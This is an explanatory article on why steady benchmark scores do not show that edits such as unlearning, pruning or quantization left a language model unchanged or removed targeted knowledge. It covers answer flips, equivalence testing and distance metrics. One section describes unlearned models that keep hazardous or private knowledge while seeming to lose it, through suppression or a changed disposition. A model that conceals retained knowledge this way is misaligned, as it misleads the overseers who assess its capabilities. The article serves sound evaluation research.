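# Why unchanged benchmark scores cannot certify what a model has lost or kept

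## What is being claimed when a changed model's benchmark scores stay the same?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It computes these probabilities using its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the predictions fit a huge body of writing. Whatever the model has learned about chemistry or French grammar is somewhere in those numbers, with no index to show where. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, but the activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from its weights and the prompt, are different for every prompt.

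Nobody can read a model's knowledge directly from its weights, so developers judge the model mostly by its answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking them, and the score is usually the percentage right. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks. It has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. Students gathered the questions from free online sources.

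Developers keep changing models after the main training, and they have to check each change for side effects. Usually they run MMLU or a similar benchmark before and after. If the score barely moves, they report that the model kept its general ability. Readers tend to take this as the much stronger claim that nothing else about the model changed.

### Four kinds of edit

An edit is any deliberate change to a trained model. The common kinds are fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and unlearning.

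Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, or to make a general model better at a task such as writing medical notes. Pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least, so the model needs less memory and may run faster. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one less precisely. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, but 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. People prune and quantize to run the same model on cheaper hardware.

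Unlearning trains a finished model further so that it loses chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen data. One reason to do this is that European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased. Authors and newspapers also sue over copyrighted text, and some developers don't want to release a model that can help with a bioweapon. Most unlearning is fine-tuning with an unusual objective. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, distinguish it from pruning, which shrinks a model without selecting any particular knowledge, whereas unlearning has to remove specific information and leave the rest alone.

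The surest way to do that would be to train a new model, called a retain model, from scratch without the unwanted data. This is prohibitively expensive for a large language model, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds that outside auditors cannot access the proprietary training data anyway. Developers therefore approximate the result using a forget set, which holds the material the model should lose, and usually a retain set, which holds material it should keep.

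Four methods come up again and again:

- Gradient ascent runs training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the model's prediction error on a text, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set.
- Gradient difference does the same while training normally on the retain set. It minimizes the error on the retain set minus the error on the forget set.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats each forget-set answer as a bad answer to steer away from, and eases off once the model has become unlikely to give it.
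- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations. It pushes the activations that forget-set text produces towards a random direction, and holds those for retain-set text where they were.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) was designed to fix a problem with gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent pushes on an example about as strongly after the model has stopped predicting it, so the weights keep changing and the model soon produces gibberish. Gradient ascent minimizes log p, where p is the probability the model now gives to the unwanted answer, and log p has no lower limit. NPO instead minimizes (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p₀ is the probability the model originally gave to that answer and β is a setting the developer chooses. This expression flattens out at zero as p shrinks.

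### What the tests contain

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built the standard test for hazardous knowledge. Experts wrote 4,157 four-option questions on biological, cyber and chemical weapons for its first version (later papers count 3,668). Publishing dangerous questions could spread the knowledge they test, so the questions cover precursors, related topics and components of the dangerous material instead. The benchmark is therefore a proxy even before any unlearning, though a reasonable one, because the models scored about the same on the public set as on 122 biology questions that the team withheld as too sensitive.

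Privacy and copyright have their own tests. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are fictional, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. Training a retain model takes only one more short round of fine-tuning. For *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real text, with BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books as forget sets. They checked whether the unlearned model could still recite the texts or answer questions about them, and whether it showed signs of having been trained on them. They also measured what the model kept, and whether a method could handle large removals and successive requests.

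### The usual table

Li and colleagues tried to remove the biological and cyber knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They used a method they called CUT, a forerunner of RMU. These are some of their results, including those for LLMU, an earlier method:

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
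| After CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| After LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 1.00 |

Random guessing on four-option questions averages 25%. MT-Bench grades conversation, with 1 as the lowest score. The CUT row shows the result unlearning researchers hope for: the score on the targeted knowledge is close to chance, and the general score is down by 1.5 points.

The general score doesn't always stay "almost unmoved". In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on the same base model, and the WMDP scores again landed between about 26% and 31%. But MMLU dropped from 58.5% to 50.1% after NPO, 49.4% after RMU and 44.4% after gradient difference.

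### Two inferences from one row

Readers of the CUT row conclude that the model lost nothing else because its MMLU score held, and that the hazardous knowledge is gone because its WMDP score fell. These conclusions rest on different columns, and either can be false while the other is true.

A claim about an edit may be that it is narrow or that it is complete. An edit is narrow if it changes nothing beyond its target, within a stated tolerance. It is complete if it leaves the target neither usable nor recoverable within a stated effort. Without these limits no edit would meet either definition, because almost any change to the weights shifts some probability, and anyone with enough data and computing power can teach a model the subject again. Pruning and quantization have no target to remove, so only their narrowness can be checked.

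Concluding from unchanged benchmark scores that a change was narrow means generalizing from a sample to everything the model can do. MMLU covers 57 subjects in one format, and even there the total can hide flips, where answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When Li and colleagues split MMLU by subject, they reported that scores in college biology and college computer science had survived CUT, while those in virology and computer security, the subjects nearest the target, had dropped a great deal. Such adjacent knowledge is harmless in itself, and a medical student might ask an introductory virology question.

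Maini and colleagues saw the same pattern on TOFU when they used gradient difference to remove 5% of the invented authors from Llama-2-7B. The model's answers got much worse for the other invented authors and somewhat worse for real authors, but stayed roughly the same for general world facts. Someone who had tested only the world facts would have concluded that the edit was narrow.

Claiming that a model has completely lost some knowledge means inferring what its weights contain from how it behaves. Li and colleagues conceded that answer accuracy cannot show whether the knowledge is fully gone, so they also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read the right answers from the model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which is evidence that CUT removes the knowledge, though from only one kind of probe. The evidence is weaker for gradient ascent and related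 methods. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found no theory that guarantees removal, no direct evidence of it, and a growing number of results that look like suppression, including knowledge that returns after a little further training.

Comparing an unlearned model with a retain model, which has never seen the removed data, is a stricter check than looking for a low score. On TOFU's smallest task, removing 1% of the data, the unlearned Llama-2-7B models kept their general ability. Maini and colleagues then compared how strongly these models and a retain model favoured true answers over false ones. The difference was statistically significant in every case (p ≤ 0.01), so none of the unlearned models was equivalent to a model that had never seen the data.

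### Four conditions behind one low score

A target score near chance is compatible with at least four different conditions of the model.

The knowledge may be absent from the weights, which is the condition readers of the table have in mind. The model would then fail however you worded the request, just as someone who never learned Portuguese can't translate a Portuguese letter.

The knowledge may also be present but not expressed. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment on TOFU in which a model unlearned by gradient ascent made up an answer to the full question but answered correctly when given only part of it. Maini and colleagues raise a subtler possibility, that the model's top answer changes while the probability of the old answer stays just as high.

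The model's disposition to answer may have changed instead. A bank clerk knows your balance and won't read it out over the phone. With the neighbour's name, recall fails; with the clerk, recall works and a habit overrides it. One of the TOFU baselines trains exactly such a habit, by rewarding "I do not know" on the forget set. Multiple choice makes a plain refusal impossible, because the usual marking takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability. It does not rule out other habits. A model that always favoured "A" would score about 25% on a balanced test, whatever it knew. (A score far *below* 25% would actually suggest that the knowledge was still there, since a model can't reliably avoid right answers without some way of telling which they are.)

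Last, the model may have broken down, so that it fails on every subject, as a person with a high fever might. Breakdown can also be limited to one topic. Yang and colleagues had another language model grade answers to TOFU's forget-set questions for fluency, relevance and accuracy. An 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 6.14 before unlearning and 0.26 after RMU. This drop is expected because RMU scrambles activations on purpose, but incoherent output on a topic is poor evidence about what the weights still hold.

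General scores are open to some of the same confusion, because a multiple-choice score can hold up reasonably well in a model that nobody could use. The model in the LLMU row had fallen to the bottom of the conversation scale, but it still got 59.5% on WMDP biology and 45.2% on MMLU, because picking the likeliest of four letters requires no writing.

### Why people use benchmarks anyway

Benchmark scores are quick to compute. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, timed unlearning and evaluation on TOFU with small models. One unlearning run took between 10 and 37 minutes, a full evaluation took less than 5, and a single well-chosen measure took a few seconds. Speed matters because small changes in an unlearning method's settings greatly affect the results, and a developer may need half a dozen runs or more to find a good one.

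Developers who try many settings keep the run with the best scores, and on WMDP they measure retention with MMLU. The MMLU score in a finished paper therefore partly reflects this selection, which makes it weaker evidence about abilities that weren't used to choose the run.

Benchmarks also make results comparable. Qiu and colleagues list about thirty later papers that used TOFU and 17 that used WMDP. Because papers that use the same benchmark share its questions, a reader can compare a method from 2024 with one from 2026, which would be very hard if every team wrote its own test.

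Benchmarks do detect severe damage. LLMU's thirteen-point fall on MMLU was enough to disqualify it. When Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on MUSE, most reduced the model's memory of the books and articles, but they often also damaged its general usefulness, which showed in the scores. A large fall on a broad test is good evidence that an edit was not narrow, but an unchanged score rules out only damage that was large enough, and of the right kind, to change it.

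## How can a score stay the same while the answers change?

Ask a model the same question before and after an edit, and there are four possible outcomes: right both times, wrong both times, right then wrong, or wrong then right. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, and the model gets 70% of them right before the edit and 70% after it. These counts would give that result:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
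|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The old score comes from the total of the first row and the new score from the total of the first column. Both totals include the same 600 questions, which cancel when you subtract one score from the other. That leaves the number of answers gained minus the number lost, divided by the number of questions, (100 − 100) / 1,000 = 0. The change in score therefore shows only the difference between the two kinds of flip, not how many there were. Here the model lost 100 correct answers, a tenth of the test and one in seven of the questions it used to get right. The same two scores would also fit an edit that flipped no answers, or one that flipped 300 each way.

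Cancellation like this is common in practice. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one benchmark or one subject. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. Across all 1,707, the median share of questions that flipped between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy. In the most extreme case, a 198-question MMLU subject, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. That was a crudely compressed model from 2023, and on such a short test the two counts can easily match by chance.

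### Why one fact does not make up for another

Gains and losses that cancel out matter less when a benchmark samples a single skill. If a model fails 100 multiplication problems that it used to solve and solves 100 others that it used to fail, its skill at multiplication may be about the same. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that knowledge is different. Knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. If a model forgets the syntax of a cloud service and learns a rule about arrays, the new rule doesn't help a programmer who needs that syntax.

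They therefore count the two kinds of flip separately. Forgetting (F) is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it. Backward transfer is the share it answered incorrectly before and correctly after. In the example, both are 10%.

Some of these flips come from guessing, and Harmon and colleagues try to subtract them. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. For every lucky guess there are then k − 1 unlucky ones, so a model with accuracy a gets (1 − a) / (k − 1) of the test right by luck. For 70% on four-option questions this comes to 10%, which leaves 60% that the model actually knew. To estimate how much forgetting is due to chance, they multiply the lucky share before the edit by the share of wrong answers after it:

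F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

In the example this is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%, so the correction reduces forgetting from 10% to 7%. It reduces backward transfer by the same amount. Losing 7 of the 60 points attributed to the model's knowledge is a loss of about 12%, even though the test score did not change. (The paper illustrates the correction with a drop from 80% to 70% and puts corrected forgetting at "about 6%", but the formula gives 8%.)

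### What models lost at each stage of training

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 trained models with the versions they started from. They used 12 public benchmarks covering nearly 100 subjects, and had the models reason in writing before answering. These are some of the totals, after the correction for chance:

| Kind of training | Model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 8.0% | 4.2% |
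| Further training on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B Instruct | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning, from a raw text predictor | QwQ 32B | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Reasoning, from an assistant, little data | LIMO 32B | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, from an assistant, much data | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Reasoning, from an assistant, much data | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% |
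| Reasoning, from an assistant, much data | INTELLECT-2 32B | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, produced a result very close to the worked example. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B's chance-corrected accuracy fell only from 66.2% to 65.8%, even though the model lost almost 9% of the questions and gained almost 9%. Instruction-tuned models tended to get better at mathematics and worse at general knowledge and a category called "culture". The 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, for example, gained 19.0% of the mathematics questions and lost 16.5% of the culture ones. The culture category contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so its results are weak evidence about culture in general.

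Further training on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting and brought few gains elsewhere. Larger models lost a somewhat smaller share of what they had known. Training raw text predictors to reason gave the biggest gains, mostly in mathematics and logic, and caused little forgetting outside culture and general knowledge. In models that were already assistants, a small amount of reasoning data caused little gain or forgetting. With large amounts, the results ranged from almost no change to the loss of more than a quarter of the questions, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the range. Averaging an edited model's weights with the original's did not reliably reduce the forgetting.

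Most of these losses are smaller than earlier research would suggest. Harmon and colleagues list about a dozen previous studies, most of which reported medium or high forgetting. They think the difference comes from the training setups, because earlier researchers often trained a model on one artificial task after another, which is not how developers build the models people use. So ordinary training doesn't usually destroy a model's knowledge, but it can replace a noticeable part of it while the average score stays the same.

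An answer can change from right to wrong without the model losing any knowledge. Fine-tuning can hide an ability that the model still has. The scoring software also missed answers when some of the code models put them inside programs and others gave a number where the test required a letter. The choice of scoring software can affect the score more than editing the model does. When Singh changed only the rule for finding the final answer in one unedited model's responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

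### How many flips would an unedited model produce?

The chance correction assumes that the guesses before and after an edit are independent, which is doubtful for two nearly identical models. If the original leaned slightly towards option C on a question it couldn't answer, the edited model probably leans towards C as well. Lucky guesses then tend to stay correct, so the correction subtracts some real losses.

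The formula can also underestimate how many answers were lost through luck. It multiplies the lucky share by the model's overall error rate, 30% in the example. But a model will mostly have to guess at the same questions again, and a random guess at those is wrong 75% of the time. A model that knew the same 600 answers before and after, and guessed afresh at the other 400, would lose 400 × ¼ × ¾ = 75 answers through luck alone, and gain another 75. Guessing could therefore explain anywhere from none to about 75 of the 100 lost answers, and the formula's figure of 30 is one possibility within that range.

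It is better to measure this noise, which can be done by running the unedited model twice. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) did so in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, using the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on 25,282 questions. They set the model to choose the most likely token at every step, which in theory makes its answers repeatable. When they ran the same command again, 1.3% of the questions flipped. On different hardware or software, 2.4% to 2.8% flipped. This happens because computers round every intermediate result, so adding the same numbers in a different order changes the last digits, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Many of the questions were multiple-choice and the model got only 42% right, so far more than 1.3% would have flipped if it had guessed afresh on each run. At least in this setting, the model mostly repeats its guesses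 from one run to the next.

They carry over less well when the model picks its tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran an unedited 7-billion-weight model twice on 40 hard mathematics and programming tasks, with moderate randomness. The model got the same result, right or wrong, on only 31 of them. Harmon and colleagues used a similar amount of randomness. Their closest equivalent to a rerun is INTELLECT-2, which they suspect had barely changed from its original. It lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. If that is roughly the noise in their method, the noise is much smaller than the 8.9% that Qwen2.5-Coder lost. But INTELLECT-2 is a strong model, and a weaker one would have low confidence in its answers to more questions, so more of its results would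 probably flip by chance.

Kaplan calls the comparison of a model with itself a null test. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise or a fault in the experiment. Kaplan's later paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), applies the same idea to fine-tuning that might make a model behave badly. If a study reports that a model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9%, readers can't interpret the increase without knowing how much two runs of the unchanged model would differ. Few studies report this. The closest published figures Kaplan found were for unchanged versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where 2.8% and 7.0% of answers differed between runs.

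More reruns also help to tell a lost answer from an unlucky one. If a model got a question right in nine runs out of ten before an edit and one out of ten after it, something changed, whereas a drop from six to five is probably chance. Kübler and colleagues ran the unedited Llama ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, adding a little randomness each time. The outcome never varied on 5,604 questions. They then compared the original with a 4-bit version, which flipped 2,472 answers. About six in seven of these flips were on questions where the original's results had already varied. The other 356 are more worrying because the original's results on those questions had not varied.

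Kübler and colleagues argue against judging an edit by its flips at all. They quantized the same Llama model to 8 bits in two different ways, which flipped 8.7% and 9.0% of the answers. The first version was as accurate as the original and the second was 0.79 points worse, so the flip rate could not distinguish the harmless edit from the harmful one. This is a good objection to using flips to judge whether a model got worse on average, but a weaker one to using them to judge whether an edit was narrow. The model flips 1.3% of its answers when nothing has changed, so a flip rate of 8.7% shows that the edit had an effect. Many of the extra flips may be unimportant near-ties, but the accuracy figure can't establish that.

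### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

When a paper says that an edit caused no significant change, it usually means that a statistical test failed to find one. The right test here uses the flips. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out that when you compare two results on the same items, only the items that changed carry information about which is better. If the edit made the model neither better nor worse, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The test checks whether the split between losses and gains is more lopsided than chance would plausibly produce.

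In the example, the 200 flips split evenly into 100 losses and 100 gains, so there is no sign of harm. The losses would have to reach 113 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the edit had flipped only 20 answers, 15 losses would have been enough. That is a net drop of ten questions, which would be well within chance if there were 200 flips. The more answers an edit changes, the harder it is to tell whether it did harm overall.

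The measured change of zero has a margin of error. When gains and losses are equal, the standard error of the change is the square root of the flip rate divided by the number of questions. Here that is √(0.2 / 1,000), or 1.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 2.8 points. The 1,000 questions represent a much larger pool that the test could have used, and across that pool the model may have become almost 3 points worse or better.

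Someone who had only the two scores and treated them as results from separate tests would get an even wider interval, plus or minus 4.0 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends analysing the differences question by question. Using that method on 20,282 questions, Kübler and colleagues could detect a drop as small as 0.3 points in a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

Averaging several runs narrows the interval further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two sources of noise, the model's varying answers to the same question and the choice of questions. More runs reduce only the first, but Wang found that it is usually the larger. If you compared only overall scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. If you compared them question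 by question and averaged several runs, 2 to 4 points would be enough.

Even a good test for differences can't show that there is none, because a small enough test will miss almost any difference. To support a claim of "no change", a developer needs an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any change is small. Before seeing the results, the developer chooses a margin, the largest change they will treat as no change, so that they can't pick one to fit the results. Then they run two tests, one to rule out that the model got worse by the margin or more, and one to rule out that it got better by the margin or more. At the 5% level, both succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin.

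The 90% interval in the example is plus or minus 2.3 points. The edit would pass with a margin of 3 points and fail with a margin of 2. With the stricter margin, the same 1,000 answers show neither that the model changed nor that it stayed the same. An edit that truly made no difference to accuracy, but flipped a fifth of the answers, would need about 4,300 questions to have an 80% chance of passing at 2 points. At 1 point it would need four times as many. (Singh gives a formula for these numbers that would ask for only about 3,100 questions at 2 points, but that many would give a 60% chance of passing.)

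At a 2-point margin, about seven in ten of the comparisons in Singh's collection fall into this gap, where the compressed model is neither detectably different from the original nor demonstrably equivalent to it. Many of those comparisons used short tests on single subjects, so a developer who ran a whole benchmark would often get a clearer result. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and found that none had set a margin in advance or included the question-by-question results a reader would need to check the claim. But most of the claims Singh could assess had used enough questions. Singh had enough information to assess 11, and judged that ten of them had enough for a 2-point margin.

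Setting a margin is practical. In the study of cheaper ways to run a model, Kaplan had another language model rate answers from 1 to 7 and decided beforehand that an average change of less than 0.3 would not matter. Two sets of answers from the unedited model differed by only 0.05, as expected if the method works. The 4-bit version passed the equivalence test and the 3-bit version failed.

A model can pass an equivalence test on accuracy even if many of its answers have changed, because the test limits only the net change. In a 4,300-question version of the example, the model could lose 430 correct answers, gain 430 others, and still pass with a margin of 2 percentage points. A developer who claims that an edit was narrow therefore also has to report how many answers flipped between right and wrong, along with how many flip when the unedited model is run again.

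### An example of candid reporting

Few papers meet this standard, but some acknowledge how little their checks could have detected. When asked for a long list, such as the 88 constellations, the Gemma 4 models sometimes repeat the same entry until they run out of space. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by changing a few of the models' internal units. To look for side effects, they tested four edited models on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks that they had not used to choose the edits.

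The team published all twelve 95% intervals, each of which includes zero, and said that the runs "show no measurable shift but have limited precision" rather than claiming that the edits did no harm. One model scored 81.6% both before and after the edit on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, with an interval of plus or minus 4.8 points. The smallest model, E2B, dropped from 80.8% to 77.4% on the reading test BoolQ, with an interval from a loss of 8.4 points to a gain of 1.6. A 5-point loss in reading comprehension is well within that interval.

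The team also noted that it had computed these intervals as if the two runs were independent, and that comparing the runs question by question would have narrowed them. If an edit changed 5% of the answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, the interval from such a comparison on 500 questions would be about plus or minus 2 points. More questions would narrow it further, but only for the abilities these benchmarks measure. The clearest side effect appeared in a different kind of test, in which the team gave E2B new list-making prompts and let it reason first. The original model finished its answer within the length limit in 44 of 48 runs, while the edited model did so in 33.

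## What do pruned and quantized models lose while their scores hold?

Researchers studied this question in image classifiers before they studied it in language models. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and removed between 30% and 90% of the weights during training. The unpruned models classified 76.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 75.9% for models with half their weights removed and 75.0% for models with 70% removed.

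The team trained 30 models at each level of pruning and 30 without any to find the images that pruning affected. They called an image a "pruning identified exemplar" if the label that the pruned models chose most often differed from the one that the unpruned models chose most often. At 90% pruning, 5,136 of the 50,000 test images qualified.

Most of these exemplars were hard even for unpruned models, which classified only about 40% of a sample correctly. Eighty-five people also described 1,230 images without being told which were exemplars. Of the exemplars, 44% required telling apart very similar categories, such as rock crabs and fiddler crabs, compared with 9% of the other images. The exemplars were also more likely to show several objects (59% against 40%) and to have a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%). So some of the apparent loss from pruning was on images that had no single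 correct label.

The losses were uneven across categories. At 70% pruning, 372 of the 1,000 categories changed significantly relative to overall accuracy, and the average loss was much larger than the average gain. Smaller counts are weaker evidence, because testing 1,000 categories at the 5% level flags about 50 by chance, and 30% pruning flagged only 68. Hooker and colleagues concluded that quantization harms categories less unevenly than pruning, because one kind of 8-bit quantization affected 119 categories and 90% pruning affected 637. But the 8-bit model had the same accuracy as the 30% pruned model, in which only 68 categories were affected.

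Changes like these can reach users before anyone notices. *Compress and Compare* (Boggust, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2024) recounts a case from interviews with developers in which an object detector's output became jittery after quantization. The team found out only when they ran the detector on a device for a demonstration.

### Flips in language models

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) quantized Llama 2 and Yi chat models in six ways and counted flips on seven benchmarks. Accuracy mostly stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only 8-bit GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate as it rounds each one, flipped almost no answers.

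Pruning had a similar effect. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and Dutta and colleagues removed the last few from a Llama model with 13 billion weights. Its MMLU accuracy hardly changed, but flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed. Flips also rose steadily when they removed individual weights instead. Harder tests had more flips. Two quantization schemes flipped 12% to 30% of the answers on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, but only 2% to 4% on a trivia quiz.

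The team then tested free-form answers on MT-Bench's 80 two-part questions, with GPT-4 as the grader. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 before quantization and between 6.80 and 7.23 after it. When the team read the answers, they found that a 4-bit version ignored an instruction to open a story with a given sentence and included a book from 1954 in a list of books published after 1980.

This evidence is weaker than the flip counts. The 8-bit GPTQ version, which had almost no flips, still scored 0.2 lower than the original. An 8-bit version of the 13-billion-weight model scored 0.35 higher than its original, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading. If noise can add 0.35, it could also account for much of a 0.4-point drop. They call their own reading of the answers subjective. They treat flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not lead to visibly worse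 results.

### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

You might expect compression to cause many more losses than gains, because a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. On a four-option question, a right answer can also change to any of three wrong options, while a wrong answer can be corrected only by changing to the one right option.

Dutta and colleagues explain the balance using the top margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two options. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B's average margin was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Quantization shifts all the probabilities a little, which is more likely to swap the top two options when the margin is small. A 4-bit version therefore changed 5.0% of the original model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

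Suppose a model with these rates gets 600 of 1,000 questions right before compression. After compression, 30 of those answers become wrong, and 53 of the 400 wrong answers change. If those 53 spread evenly over the other three options, about 18 become right and the score drops by 1.2 points. But a model with partial knowledge of a question often ranks the right option second. If half of the 53 change to the right option, the model gains about 26 right answers and the score drops by only 0.4 points, even though 56 answers switched between right and wrong.

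Gains and losses need not balance this way. At the same rates, a model that got 900 questions right would lose 45 answers and gain about 7, because it has so few wrong answers to correct. A stronger model would probably have wider margins and change fewer answers, but its gains should still offset less of its losses. Accuracy may therefore reveal damage better on tests where a model originally got nearly everything right.

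Later work mostly supports the idea that quantization acts like undirected noise. Felicio's *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. Where the top two tokens were nearly tied, the alterations pushed them closer together about as often as they pushed them apart. Confident answers may behave differently. *HiFA4* (2026) tested a simple 4-bit version of attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. This version narrowed the gap between the top two options even on questions the model still got right, a change that accuracy doesn't measure.

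### Measuring distance from the original

Dutta and colleagues distinguish capability metrics such as accuracy, which compare a compressed model's output with the right answer, from distance metrics, which compare it with the original model's output. They argue that distance metrics suit compression better, because the aim is a more efficient copy of the same model. Counting flips is a simple distance metric, though it ignores changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those changes would have raised their flip figures on MMLU by about 43%.

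Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses the probabilities themselves. If the original model gives each possible next token v the probability p(v), and the compressed model gives it q(v), the divergence is

KL = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

KL divergence sums over all possible next tokens, and researchers average the result over many positions in a text. It is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose the original model gives two options 60% and 40%. If the compressed model gives them 40% and 60%, the more likely option changes and the divergence is 0.08. If it gives them 80% and 20%, the more likely option stays the same but the divergence is 0.10. KL divergence therefore detects changes in probability that leave the answer the same, and a larger value doesn't necessarily mean that more answers changed.

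Perplexity, another common check on compressed models, is a capability metric equal to e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. Changes in opposite directions cancel in that average. A model that gives two successive tokens a probability of 0.25 each has a perplexity of 4. If compression changes those probabilities to 0.5 and 0.125, their product is the same and the perplexity is still 4. In general, adding noise that averages zero to the log-probabilities leaves their average unchanged, however large the noise. KL divergence can't cancel like this because it is never negative at any position. In Dutta and colleagues' plot for a Wikipedia text, the changes looked roughly like symmetric noise, although the team treats this only as an analogy.

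KL figures are hard to interpret on their own. Felicio explains that a small disturbance changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to its size, but KL in proportion to its size squared. Cutting KL to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed tokens. A simpler measure, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In Felicio's data, the share of positions where the top token changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation. KL ranked compressed models almost perfectly when they shared the same original model and were compared on the same text. When these differed, KL put a pair in the wrong order about 11% of the time, compared with about 1% for total variation.

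No distance metric shows whether a change did harm. Felicio compared two pruned versions of a small Gemma model that were about equally far from the original and changed nearly the same share of tokens. One lost 33.3 points on GSM8K and the other gained 4.8.

Some developers already choose between compressed versions of a model by measuring how far each one's outputs are from the original's. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), several 4-bit recipes barely differed on benchmarks, with a median spread under 0.4% and individual swings of up to 3.2 points. The developers relied mainly on KL divergence and on how often the top token matched the original's, measured over 2.1 million tokens of the long, multi-step work the model is meant for. Large models can also keep their benchmark scores while their output probabilities change. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language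 Models* (2026), a 4-bit Llama with 70 billion weights kept 99.9% of its average score on seven benchmarks but scored 0.954 on a measure of fidelity to the original's probabilities, below the 0.99 threshold.

### Long answers

Multiple-choice tests usually require no writing, but a model that reasons step by step may produce thousands of tokens, and a mistake in any of them can affect those that follow. If compression added a 0.1% chance per token of an unrecoverable mistake, the model would still finish 88% of 130-token answers without one, but only 4% of 3,200-token answers. Real models recover from some mistakes, so this example exaggerates the effect, but it shows why short tests could miss the damage.

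Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*. These are their results for one quantization method, HQQ. The general average covers three tests of common sense and broad knowledge, and AIME25 is a mathematics competition.

| Model | Precision | General average | GSM8K | AIME25 | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 bits | 63.7% | 94% | 76.7% | |
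| | 4 bits | 62.3% | 95% | 70.0% | +6% |
| | 3 bits | 62.7% | 93% | 26.7% | +292% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 bits | 73.0% | 97% | 86.7% | |
| | 4 bits | 73.3% | 97% | 86.7% | +4% |
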